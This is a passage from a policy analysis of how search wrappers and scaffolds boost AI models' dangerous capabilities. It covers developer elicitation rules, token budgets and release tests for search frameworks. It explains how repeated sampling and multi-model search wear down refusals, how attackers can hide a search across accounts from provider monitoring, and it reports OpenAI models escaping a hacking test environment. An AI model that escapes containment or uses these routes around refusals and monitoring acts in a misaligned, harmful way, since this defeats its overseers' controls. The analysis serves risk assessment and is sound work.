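CSIS recommends that a description of a threat specify the harmful outcome, the actor, what that actor already has and which obstacle the model would weaken. For search, the actor's most important resources are money for computing, the skill to build a wrapper and a way to check attempts. A criminal group with a private copy of a company's software may have all three, while a novice in a laboratory may have no quick way to check a model's suggestions.

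Test results can depend heavily on what the attacker starts with. In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) asked two open-weight models to turn known software flaws into working exploits, with a limit of 5 million tokens. On 24 of the tasks, they compared runs that started from a description of the flaw with runs that also included a demonstration giving strong but incomplete control. The demonstration raised MiMo V2.6 Pro's successes from 11 to 18 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 14 to 17, and the typical run used far fewer tokens. A test that always starts from scratch would understate how much these models help an attacker who has already done part of the work.

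Proxy tasks can also exaggerate what a wrapper could add. Developers prefer tasks that a computer can mark, because they need to test many models quickly. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a group of government bodies, warns that automation pushes evaluators towards abilities that are easy to score. Search also works best on tasks that are easy to score, so the proxy will overstate the gain if the real task can't be checked in the same way. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) partly addresses this by combining automated "scalable evaluations" for every model it covers with "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or testing by outside experts, where the evidence calls for them.

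Search enters most directly during elicitation, when testers choose a scaffold, a number of attempts, a token budget and a rule for picking the final answer. They often use a version of the model that rarely refuses, because testers learn little about a model's ability from a refusal. In Saebo and colleagues' main tests, five of seven closed models refused every request the researchers had classed as risky. Those results show how well the models' refusals worked in that test, but not what an attacker could do after getting past them.

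The threshold usually combines a description of a dangerous ability with a test score that suggests the model may have it. OpenAI's "High" cybersecurity threshold, for example, covers a model that automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. Whether a model "automates" a task depends on search. A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts can automate a task if failures matter little and software can detect the success, but not if someone has to inspect every attempt.

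Some thresholds also fix the baseline for measuring how much a model helps. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has the tools of 2021. For novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of the baseline. With a fixed baseline, a wrapper's gains count in full even if last year's wrappers were nearly as good, which partly answers the objection that a series of small increases can each look harmless. However, OpenAI and Google both allow themselves to consider other companies' models when deciding how strong their safeguards need to be, so a moving baseline can still affect the final decision.

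### What the policies require

OpenAI is the most explicit about scaffolds. It aims to approximate everything the attacker in its threat model could get an AI model to do, so it commits to testing with the best scaffolds available at the time and the highest-capability settings. If it planned to publish a model's parameters, it would also test fine-tuned versions, because attackers could train the model further.

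Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) commits the company to testing models with "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations", to assess the systems that people are likely to build with a model rather than the model alone. Google acknowledges that other people may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than Google does in its tests, and concludes that its evaluations need to be conservative.

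Anthropic's rules have become less specific. Its May 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* required researchers to show that they could not get sufficiently useful results from the model, even with resources like those of realistic attackers. They had to consider scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting. The main text of the 2026 policy has no rule on scaffolds, attempts or token budgets. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Instead, it publishes regular risk reports, in which it must present its evidence and argue for its conclusions.

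The 2026 policy's main text also has no threshold for cyberattacks, where the evidence that search helps is strongest. The 2025 version called for continuing assessment of them but set no threshold either. OpenAI and Google have formal cyber thresholds. Anthropic has still acted on the risk, restricting Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability, but outsiders have no published cyber threshold against which to judge such a decision.

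The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models who choose to sign it. It defines elicitation as systematic work to measure the full range of what a model can probably achieve. According to *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, the main rule is that signatories must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and match the abilities of potential misusers, for example by adapting inference compute, scaffolding and tools. The code also lists access to computing power and the ability to run a model in parallel among the possible sources of risk, and large-scale search requires both.

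Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary because developers can show compliance with the EU's AI Act in other ways. The European Commission's powers to enforce the underlying rules were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft misuse guidelines, published through the American standards agency NIST, are more useful for the first step of the procedure because they focus on marginal risk. NIST has also written separate guidance on automated tests, where elicitation is called "performance optimisation".

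| Text | Scaffolds and inference compute | Attackers to represent | Later improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Best available scaffolds, highest-capability settings | The attacker in each threat model | Treats each test as a lower bound and reassesses as needed |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting | Realistic attackers, including moderately resourced groups | New assessment after six months of improvements |
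| Anthropic, July 2026 | No rule in the main text | From people with basic training to well-resourced teams | Risk report every three to six months |
| Google, April 2026 | "Appropriate" scaffolding and inference compute | Those in its risk scenarios | Early-warning thresholds with a safety buffer |
| *Code of Practice for GPAI*, July 2025 | State-of-the-art elicitation, including adapted inference compute | Potential misusers of the model | Monitoring after release |

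OpenAI, Google and Anthropic set no minimum number of attempts or tokens in their rules for capability tests. This is reasonable, because a fixed number would soon be out of date. A limit of 2 million tokens might have seemed generous in 2024, but newer models often make progress well beyond it. However, outsiders can't check whether a company used "appropriate" compute unless it publishes how much it used.

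The EU code's rules on protecting models from theft describe attackers roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. This is a security standard rather than a budget for capability tests, but it gives a sense of scale. Runs of up to 50 million tokens in AISI's hacking tests cost about $10 on average. At that rate, €100,000 would pay for roughly 10,000 attempts at a single target, if the target could be reset. By comparison, five attempts at every task in AISI's set take only 355 runs.

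### What developers have disclosed

Policies don't guarantee thorough testing. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its original policy and found that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N (repeated sampling with selection). Anthropic (2026) states that it considered the risk of a substantial underestimate low and had begun tracking such gaps.

The number of attempts has also varied a lot. In the study of hacking agents described earlier, Wei and colleagues list 12 attempts per task for OpenAI's o3 and 30 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both now old models. The difference matters because the same model can score much higher with more attempts. If a model has a 5% chance of solving each task in one attempt, and a task counts as solved if any attempt succeeds, it would score 46% with 12 attempts and 79% with 30.

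By November 2025, Anthropic was reporting more on inference compute. The Future of Life Institute's comparison of eight developers' practices noted flexible token limits in Claude Sonnet 4.5's hacking tests. Anthropic also reported success within five attempts for some of the tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Reporting is still uneven, and most of the sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked gave no token limit. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, criticises OpenAI's policy for not discussing the details of its capability evaluations. A developer can instead publish those details with each model, which makes more sense for methods that change every few months. But it can then choose a different token limit each time, so differences between two models' results may come from the test set-ups.

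Versions sold with parallel reasoning raise a further problem because the developer supplies a search wrapper along with the model. The wrapper runs several lines of reasoning at once and combines them or chooses among them. OpenAI's commitment to test the highest-capability settings should cover this wrapper if the parallel mode is a setting of the model under test. Its policy also covers significant new features that make an earlier assessment out of date.

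Google's position is less clear. It compares checkpoints (saved versions of the model) after further training to decide whether a later version needs a full assessment. Adding a parallel mode to an unchanged checkpoint might never trigger that comparison. Missing the comparison would not matter if the original test had already used as much inference compute as the new mode, but readers can confirm this only if Google publishes both compute budgets.

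### When a test cannot rule out danger

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached "Critical", the higher of its two cybersecurity thresholds. A Critical model can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems by itself, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given a general goal.

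OpenAI introduced stricter security, expanded its monitoring and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. Its policy calls for halting further development of a Critical model until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had not concluded that Astra was Critical and did not announce a complete halt. The announcement omits the scaffold, token budget and number of attempts, so outsiders can't tell how much search contributed to the result.

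The burden of proof may matter more than the exact budget. Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to treat a model as having passed a threshold unless it could show otherwise. Under this rule, a developer that acknowledges its test was too small has to strengthen its safeguards.

In OpenAI's first round of testing, by contrast, if a model's automated scores stay below OpenAI's warning levels, the company's internal Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model is below the threshold and recommend no further action. If the scores are higher, the group can ask for deeper research. This is a strong reason to be generous with search in the first round, since a small token budget can lower a score enough to end the investigation, while a score inflated by generous elicitation may lead to some extra work.

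### Searching for a good wrapper without overfitting

AISI described its own approach in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025. The protocol covers techniques such as choosing the best of several answers, building agent scaffolds and having several copies of a model criticise one another. Researchers establish a baseline, decide what kind of analysis they will do and run a pilot study. They also fix obvious failures and record techniques that did not help, so that colleagues don't repeat them.

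AISI's protocol links these techniques to particular kinds of attacker. Someone with little technical skill might be able to write a better prompt, but building and running a system of many cooperating agents takes more expertise and computing power. The protocol's results can therefore be more informative than a single maximum score, because they can indicate which improvements each kind of attacker could achieve.

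Trying many wrappers brings back the bias from picking a winner by its test score. Suppose a team tests ten wrappers on the same 20 tasks, and each wrapper's true success rate on such tasks is 30%. If their results vary independently, the best of the ten will score about 46% on average, so the team would report a 16-point gain from a wrapper that is no better than the others.

To avoid this, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests dividing the tasks into three groups, with two to five tasks for exploration, about 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the final result. Evaluators should not look at the last group until they have finished tuning. The network's document mainly covers automated question-and-answer tests. Tests of agents are covered in other guidance, though many of the document's practices apply to both.

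If AISI applied this division to a set of 71 hacking tasks, only 14 to 21 would remain for the final measurement. Each task would then be worth 5 to 7 percentage points, which is too coarse to show whether a model is slightly above or below a threshold. The network acknowledges that its percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of tasks matters more. An evaluator with few tasks might do better to accept some overestimation than to have almost no data, especially when an underestimate would be more dangerous.

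More thorough elicitation can also make testing more dangerous. The tester gives a difficult goal and a large budget to a capable agent that rarely refuses. According to CSIS, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during a hacking evaluation of this kind in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face's systems. In its August announcement, OpenAI promised to recommend security controls to outside organisations that run high-risk tests. Very long runs with strong scaffolds are suitable only for evaluators who can contain them, which limits who can check the developers' results.

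### How a token limit can decide the outcome

In AISI's illustration, a model's success rate rises from 5% with 2 million tokens to 30% with 50 million. AISI points out that this increase could take a model past a threshold relevant to risk assessment.

Suppose a developer investigates further whenever a model scores 20% or more. If each doubling of the budget adds the same number of points, the results would be:

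| Tokens per attempt | Success rate | At or above 20%? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% | No |
| 4 million | 10% | No |
| 8 million | 16% | No |
| 16 million | 21% | Yes |
| 50 million | 30% | Yes |

The model reaches 20% at about 14 million tokens. A developer that stopped testing at 8 million could truthfully report that the model was below the threshold, while one that continued to 16 million would have to investigate.

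The developer could instead keep the shorter test and add a safety margin. But if it expects attackers to use 50 million tokens, the margin for a 2-million-token test would have to be 25 points, which is more than the threshold, so even a model that scored zero would fail. The developer could use a smaller margin if it knew that models with very low scores gain less from extra tokens, as many older models did, but it would have to run some long tests to find out.

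A compromise is to run the test at several smaller budgets and extrapolate to larger ones, which AISI suggests as a possible way to limit costs. Going from 8 million to 50 million tokens takes about 2.6 doublings, so if the estimated gain per doubling were wrong by 2 points, the prediction for 50 million would be wrong by about 5. That may be acceptable when the result is far from the threshold, but not when it is close. A model may also stop improving just beyond the last budget tested. AISI mentions results from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, suggesting that gains may not continue at very large budgets on all software tasks.

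Some of these difficulties disappear if the developer treats the score as a warning sign, because no benchmark score proves that a model could carry out a real attack. The 20% figure here is invented. A score of 21% from a long test should lead the developer to examine which tasks the model solved, how much they cost and whether a real attacker could recognise success. A score of 16% from a short test should probably lead to the same investigation if it was still rising when the test reached its token limit.

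### Wrappers built after release

Even a perfect test at release can only use the methods that exist at the time, and outsiders then have months or years to improve on them. For example, Ullah and colleagues improved the instructions given to GPT-5.4, which made it much better at reproducing software vulnerabilities without any change to the model itself. OpenAI regards any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model may do in real use.

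One way to allow for search is to leave a safety margin. Google sets alert thresholds below its danger levels, aiming to get a warning before a model reaches a danger level between two assessments. If progress speeds up, it may test more often or change the alert thresholds. It may also update a threshold that a model has already reached, if it judges that the model is still far from the danger level and the risk is acceptable. That can be reasonable when the threshold was set too low, but a threshold that moves each time a model reaches it provides little protection. To judge a change, outsiders would need to see both the old threshold and the reason for changing it.

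It is hard to determine how large a margin should be. Anthropic's original policy mentioned a scaling buffer that left room for a sixfold increase in training scale before a model became dangerous. In its 2024 review, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer, and that it could not predict buffers with confidence using its methods. It relied on rough predictions instead.

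If a buffer of that size is comparable to the 5- to 20-fold gains in Epoch AI's survey, a single good technique could also use up most or all of it before anyone trains a larger model.

Eli and Joel, working with the risk-assessment organisation SaferAI, tried to extend Epoch AI's survey into an estimate of how fast such gains grow over time. They concluded that the data were insufficient and called for experiments on how well different techniques combine. Two techniques that are each worth a fivefold increase in training compute are together worth a 25-fold increase if their effects multiply, but may be worth little more than fivefold if both correct the same mistakes. A developer therefore can't calculate a reliable margin by adding up published gains. Eli and Joel also recommended measuring gains on tasks related to dangerous capabilities, since an average across ordinary benchmarks may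 be misleading.

Retesting a model is more dependable than forecasting its gains, because it measures what the model can do. Anthropic's 2025 policy required a new comprehensive assessment after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation, including better agent scaffolds. Anthropic used time as the trigger because it had no good way to measure the size of the improvements. This rule was sensible for search wrappers, which can make an old model more capable without further training.

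The main text of the 2026 policy has no equivalent trigger. Anthropic's regular risk reports must cover every publicly available model, so they could cover new wrappers too, but the policy does not require the company to retest its models with those wrappers. OpenAI promises to follow changes in elicitation techniques and reassess its evaluations "as needed", which lets the company decide when and how to do so.

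Testing more often can lead to rushed, lower-quality elicitation. Anthropic originally planned to test every three months but extended the interval to six in 2024 to avoid this. Smaller checks between full assessments might be a reasonable compromise. METR (2025) includes an example policy, based on the EU code, with safety margins and specific triggers for both light and full evaluations. A new public wrapper that clearly beats the developer's own scaffold would be an obvious reason for a light check, and a full assessment could follow if the score rose substantially.

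AISI also suggests that elicitation experiments could help with forecasting. If an expensive wrapper enables today's model to do something dangerous, later models may be able to do it with a simple prompt, so the experiment could give developers some warning. AISI presents this as a promising idea rather than an established method.

Developers can also continue monitoring for misuse after a model is released. A company that hosts its model can look for customers who make thousands of related attempts, and Google plans to use what it learns from incidents to improve its evaluations. Monitoring can reveal methods that the testers never considered, but it may detect misuse only after the first victims have been harmed. Attackers can also hide a search by splitting it among many accounts or using stolen access, as some did in the campaigns Anthropic uncovered.

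Much less of this works for an open-weight model. Its developer can retest it and warn people, but cannot withdraw the copies others have downloaded or see how they use them. The same is true of a stolen model, which is why Anthropic's 2025 policy included some margin for what thieves might do with a model in the months after testing. For an openly released model, the margin has to cover every wrapper people may build for as long as the model remains useful, and nobody yet knows how to estimate that.

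## How authors of search frameworks assess misuse, and what they could measure

People who publish a general-purpose search framework usually compare it with simpler methods on harmless tasks. They could run the same comparison on public hacking exercises, but this seems rare. In six releases from 2025 and 2026, three sets of authors named misuse as a risk, and none measured how much their software would help an attacker.

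### What the authors wrote

Many papers include these statements because conferences ask for them. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) reproduces the checklist from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. NeurIPS asks authors to consider harms from intended use, wrong results and misuse, and suggests remedies such as restricting access to a model or monitoring for abuse. It asks them to discuss these harms rather than measure them, so a short paragraph can satisfy the checklist.

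In *AgentSwift*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) use tree search to design agents. The software recombines and rewrites an agent's workflow, memory, tools and planning, while a small trained model predicts which designs are worth testing. They write that "the enhanced capability of agents may also introduce risks of misuse", and give disinformation and unauthorised data access as examples. They also describe the framework as task-agnostic and say it does not support harmful behaviour. These two claims are hard to reconcile, because a task-agnostic framework improves whatever its user chooses to score. They then rule out foreseeable harm "when used appropriately", a condition that excludes misuse. All seven of their benchmarks test harmless tasks, including mathematics, online shopping and household tasks in a text-based world.

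Tran and colleagues, whose search returns to older partial answers, acknowledge that better reasoning "may enable misuse". Their example is that search could produce convincing but wrong answers faster when the verifier is unreliable. This is a real weakness, but an attacker would gain more from search that works well. In *ToolSearcher*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2026) also name misuse and recommend safeguards. Their method trains a model to choose among thousands of tools, so it is related to search wrappers but is not one.

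Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) discuss access rather than misuse in the ethics paragraph of *ShinkaEvolve*. They write that open code helps people who can't use proprietary systems and that needing fewer attempts helps people with little computing power, although the cost of calling models may still exclude some. The AgentSwift and Tran papers list similar benefits. Attackers can also lack money or computing power, so these benefits are directly relevant to misuse, but none of the three papers mentions this.

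Google's product announcement, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026), doesn't mention misuse either, but an announcement is weak evidence about what a company considered internally.

When Fort released AISLE's simple code scanner, nano-analyzer, he defended making it public. "You don't make software safer by hiding the tools that find its flaws," he wrote. His tests on FreeBSD measured whether cheap models can find real flaws, which an attacker would also want to know. But he presented the results as good news for defenders and did not estimate what the scanner would add to the tools attackers already had.

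| Framework | What its authors wrote about misuse | Test of misuse | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSwift | Named disinformation and unauthorised data access | None | Open code |
| Tran and colleagues | Named convincing wrong answers | None | Published method, no new models or datasets |
| ToolSearcher | Named misuse, recommended safeguards | None | Open code and data |
| ShinkaEvolve | Discussed access and cost only | None | Open code |
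| AlphaEvolve | Nothing in the 2026 announcement | None reported there | Hosted service |
| nano-analyzer | Argued that openness helps defenders | Found real flaws, but no estimate of added risk | Open code |

Six releases are too few to show how common each approach is. Papers about hacking agents, such as Fan and colleagues' work on CyberEvolver, do measure success at attacks, because attacks are their subject. A general framework could be as useful to an attacker as a hacking agent, or no use at all, and its mathematics scores can't show which.

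### Open code, a hosted service or selected testers

Google released AlphaEvolve in stages. In May 2025 it published a white paper explaining the method, *AlphaEvolve* by Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), but kept the system closed. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported at the time that Google planned to give academics early access. A private preview followed in December, according to Beyer (2026), and the general release came on 9 July 2026.

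*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists three open-source frameworks that other groups released after AlphaEvolve: OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve. ShinkaEvolve came out four months after the white paper, before the private preview had begun. Restricting access to AlphaEvolve therefore did little to restrict the method. To keep the method from attackers, Google would have had to hold back the white paper as well, and nothing in the July announcement suggests that Google was trying to do that.

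The operator of a hosted service can monitor some of its use. An AlphaEvolve customer supplies a starting program and an evaluator. The customer's software then requests candidate programs, runs the evaluator on them and sends back the scores. Google can see the programs it generates, so it could refuse a request or close an account. But the evaluator can run anywhere, so Google may see the scores without knowing what the customer is testing the programs against.

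The number of requests is also a weak warning sign. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius report that Klarna, a payments company, explored nearly 6,000 candidate programs in three weeks while speeding up the training of one of its models. An alarm triggered by a few thousand related attempts would also flag Klarna's work, so the operator has to look at what the programs do.

Releasing a wrapper only to selected testers at first can give model developers time to test it and software maintainers time to fix the flaws it finds. This makes sense if the wrapper is much better than existing ones and hard to rebuild. Otherwise, the delay mostly inconveniences honest users.

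An author can also publish the tool and withhold what it found. Fort released his scanner but not the details of the 26-year-old memory error in FreeBSD. He published only a cryptographic hash of his write-up, a short code that will let him prove later what it contained. Withholding the details gives maintainers time to repair the flaw, even if anyone could write a similar scanner.

### Easy to rebuild, but easier to download

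The best argument for openness is that withholding the code protects very little. Fort's scanner is a single file of about 1,700 lines, much of which handles the cheap model's untidy output. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open evolutionary framework that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. Because the comparison relied on published results, the budgets may have differed, and the problems were all harmless. Still, the comparison shows that outsiders can come close to the performance of a leading laboratory's system without seeing its code.

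Openness also lets maintainers scan their own software and lets independent researchers check what a wrapper can do. Both benefits are larger for users with little money, such as many open-source projects.

But a non-expert may be unable to rebuild a method that an expert can rebuild in a weekend. A finished tool saves its user from writing the code, choosing the settings and working out why the first version fails. Attackers do use such tools. Much of the operation against Thailand's Ministry of Finance reportedly ran through Hermes, an open-source agent.

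People can share the results of a search as easily as the code. Li and colleagues designed their agents using GPT-4o-mini and then ran the finished designs on other models. Their best design for household tasks scored 80.6% with GPT-4o-mini and 84.3% with DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model on which the best rival design scored 76.9%. One person could therefore pay for the search, and many others could run the resulting agent on a model that nobody monitors.

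Users of a general search framework still have to write the evaluator, and Lange and colleagues note that defining a task for ShinkaEvolve takes human expertise. Writing an evaluator is easy for a hacking exercise with a hidden string and much harder for most biology tasks. There is therefore more reason for caution about a package that includes evaluators and settings for attacks than about the general search code.

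Authors could measure how much publishing the code would help attackers who already have the paper. They could give a coding agent only the paper, ask it to rebuild the wrapper, and run the original and the rebuilt version on the same tasks. Suppose, with invented figures, that rebuilding takes a day, and that the original solves 45 of 100 tasks and the rebuilt version solves 43. Publishing the code would then save attackers about a day and let them solve two more tasks. If the rebuilt version solved only 32, withholding the code would hinder them much more.

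### A test before release

A test of marginal risk needs to include the other tools an attacker could use. In the following example, where all numbers are invented, a developer tests their new wrapper on 100 public hacking exercises that played no part in its design. The developer fixes the wrapper's settings and gives every system the same budget per task.

| System | Tasks solved (of 100) |
|---|---|
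| Cheap model in a plain loop | 30 |
| Cheap model with the new wrapper | 45 |
| Strong public model in a plain loop | 60 |

Since spending is equal, the wrapper's capability uplift is 15 percentage points. If attackers can use the strong model freely, the wrapper may add little risk, because they would do better with the strong model than with the wrapped cheap one. If the strong model refuses, they are left with the cheap model, and the wrapper's improvement from 30% to 45% is substantial. Monitoring the strong model also pushes attackers who can't risk being noticed toward the cheap one, but it has less effect on those using stolen accounts.

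The totals don't show whether the systems solve the same tasks, so the author should also count the tasks that no available option solved before. Suppose the wrapped cheap model solves all 30 original tasks and 15 more, while the strong model solves 28 of the 30 and 12 of the 15. Suppose also that an older wrapper, already free to download, solves 41 of the 45 with the same cheap model.

| What the attacker already has | Tasks solved by at least one option | New tasks from the wrapper |
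|---|---|---|
| Cheap model in a plain loop | 30 | 15 |
| The same, plus the older wrapper | 41 | 4 |
| Cheap and strong models, both in plain loops | 62 | 3 |

The same 15-point uplift corresponds to 15, 4 or 3 new tasks, depending on the baseline. The older wrapper matters as much as the strong model here. Even if every strong model refused, anyone who had downloaded the old wrapper could already get most of the new one's gain.

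Many real cases fall between these rows. A model may refuse most hacking requests, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on Cybench, and still help customers who have verified their identity. The author can report the count for each kind of attacker instead of choosing one baseline.

The author should also run the strong model inside the new wrapper. If its score rose from 60 to 68, some of the newly solved tasks might be ones that nobody could solve before, and testing only the cheap model would miss them.

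A few tasks can easily look new by chance. If the strong model solves a task half the time, a single failed run can make the task look new when the wrapped model solves it. The strong model would fail three independent runs only one time in eight, so repeating the runs makes the count more reliable, provided every system gets the same number of runs. Finding no new tasks among 100 wouldn't prove that the wrapper adds nothing, since the true share could still be as high as about 3%.

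A wrapper that helps on ordinary tasks may not help attackers, so authors need to test its effect on misuse directly. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, ran ten open-source models in two scaffolds on 396 tasks, with three runs per task. For all ten models, the scaffold with added memory either did not help or hurt performance on long tasks. The result shows that a plausible addition to an agent can make it worse, though this scaffold was not a search wrapper.

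The comparison would cost at most $3,150, which is manageable. It covers five systems: the cheap model in a plain loop and in both wrappers, and the strong model in a plain loop and in the new wrapper. Running each system three times on each of 100 tasks makes 1,500 runs, each capped at $2.10 as in *Beyond Success Rate*. The exercises are already public, so the author doesn't have to create anything dangerous.

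The result would help the author decide how to release the wrapper. If the wrapper enables no new tasks, the case for open release is strong. If it enables several, the author could look at what they involve, warn the companies that host the models, and let those companies test the wrapper before releasing it to everyone else. The result would not measure real harm, because these exercises have no defenders and a new task may be unimportant.

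### Safeguards that apply under any wrapper

A wrapper generates ideas by calling a model, so safeguards in the model, or in the service that hosts it, apply whichever wrapper makes the call. A user can remove safeguards in the wrapper's own code by editing it, or avoid them by using a different wrapper.

| Safeguard | Hosted model | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps in the model's knowledge | Apply to every call | Remain until someone trains the model further or supplies the knowledge |
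| Trained refusals | Apply to every call | Attackers can remove them |
| Filters on requests and answers | Apply to every call | Disappear |
| Identity checks and monitoring | Apply to every account | Disappear |
| Rules in the wrapper's code | Easy to remove | Easy to remove |

Refusals are especially vulnerable to search because a wrapper sends many requests. If a model refuses a harmful request 95% of the time, it has a 64% chance of complying at least once in 20 independent requests. In practice, refusals are probably not independent, since a model that refuses one version of a request tends to refuse similar ones. Repeated requests also give the host an advantage, because it can see a long run of refusals from one account.

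Using several models weakens that advantage. ShinkaEvolve can call models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek in a single run, and it shifts its calls towards the models whose edits have improved the program most. A refusal doesn't improve the program, so on a harmful task the calls would probably shift to whichever model complied. Each company would also see only part of the search. Lange and colleagues designed this selection method for efficiency and did not test how it behaves when models refuse, but another author could easily include that in a release test.

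A host's safeguards don't apply to models that users download and run themselves. After GPT-5.4-nano found the 26-year-old FreeBSD error, Fort gave the same file to five other models. Three were open-weight, and each of those three found the error in at least two-thirds of its runs. Blocking the scanner's access to OpenAI's models would therefore not have stopped it from finding the error.

### Whether search could undo Moonshot's data removal

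Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model's training is the safeguard most likely to still work after someone downloads the model. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the Chinese developer Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, its new open-weight model. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, doubling its failure rate. But the previous model had scored 33%, so Kimi K3.1 Pro still kept about five-sixths of the improvement.

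Search could recover the lost 9.5 points only if the model can sometimes solve enough of the tasks it failed. Suppose it always solves 76 of 100 tasks, solves 10 half the time and never solves the remaining 14. It would average 81% with one attempt per task and nearly 86% with five, and further attempts could not raise its score above 86%.

A better wrapper might get past that limit by letting the model look up the missing information, or test ideas on a private copy of the target until the feedback revealed what the training had left out. An attacker could also train the downloaded model on the removed material, which might be simpler than searching.

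Filtering would still have had some effect even if search brought Kimi K3.1 Pro back to 90.5%, because search would probably have improved the unfiltered model too. Moonshot could compare the two versions in the same wrapper at equal spending. If, hypothetically, the filtered model rose from 81% to 90% and the unfiltered one from 90.5% to 96%, the gap would have shrunk from 9.5 points to 6. Moonshot could also measure how much more the filtered model has to spend to reach 90.5%. Needing twice the budget would deter few attackers, but needing a hundred times as much would stop many of them.

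The comparison would be more informative on harder tasks. A test where the unfiltered model already scores 90.5% leaves little room to see what search adds, and its tasks may not need much of the specialised knowledge that Moonshot removed. A benchmark of complete exploits would be better. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 often made partial progress on ExploitBench but never gained full control, so a single missing technique could determine whether an attack succeeds.
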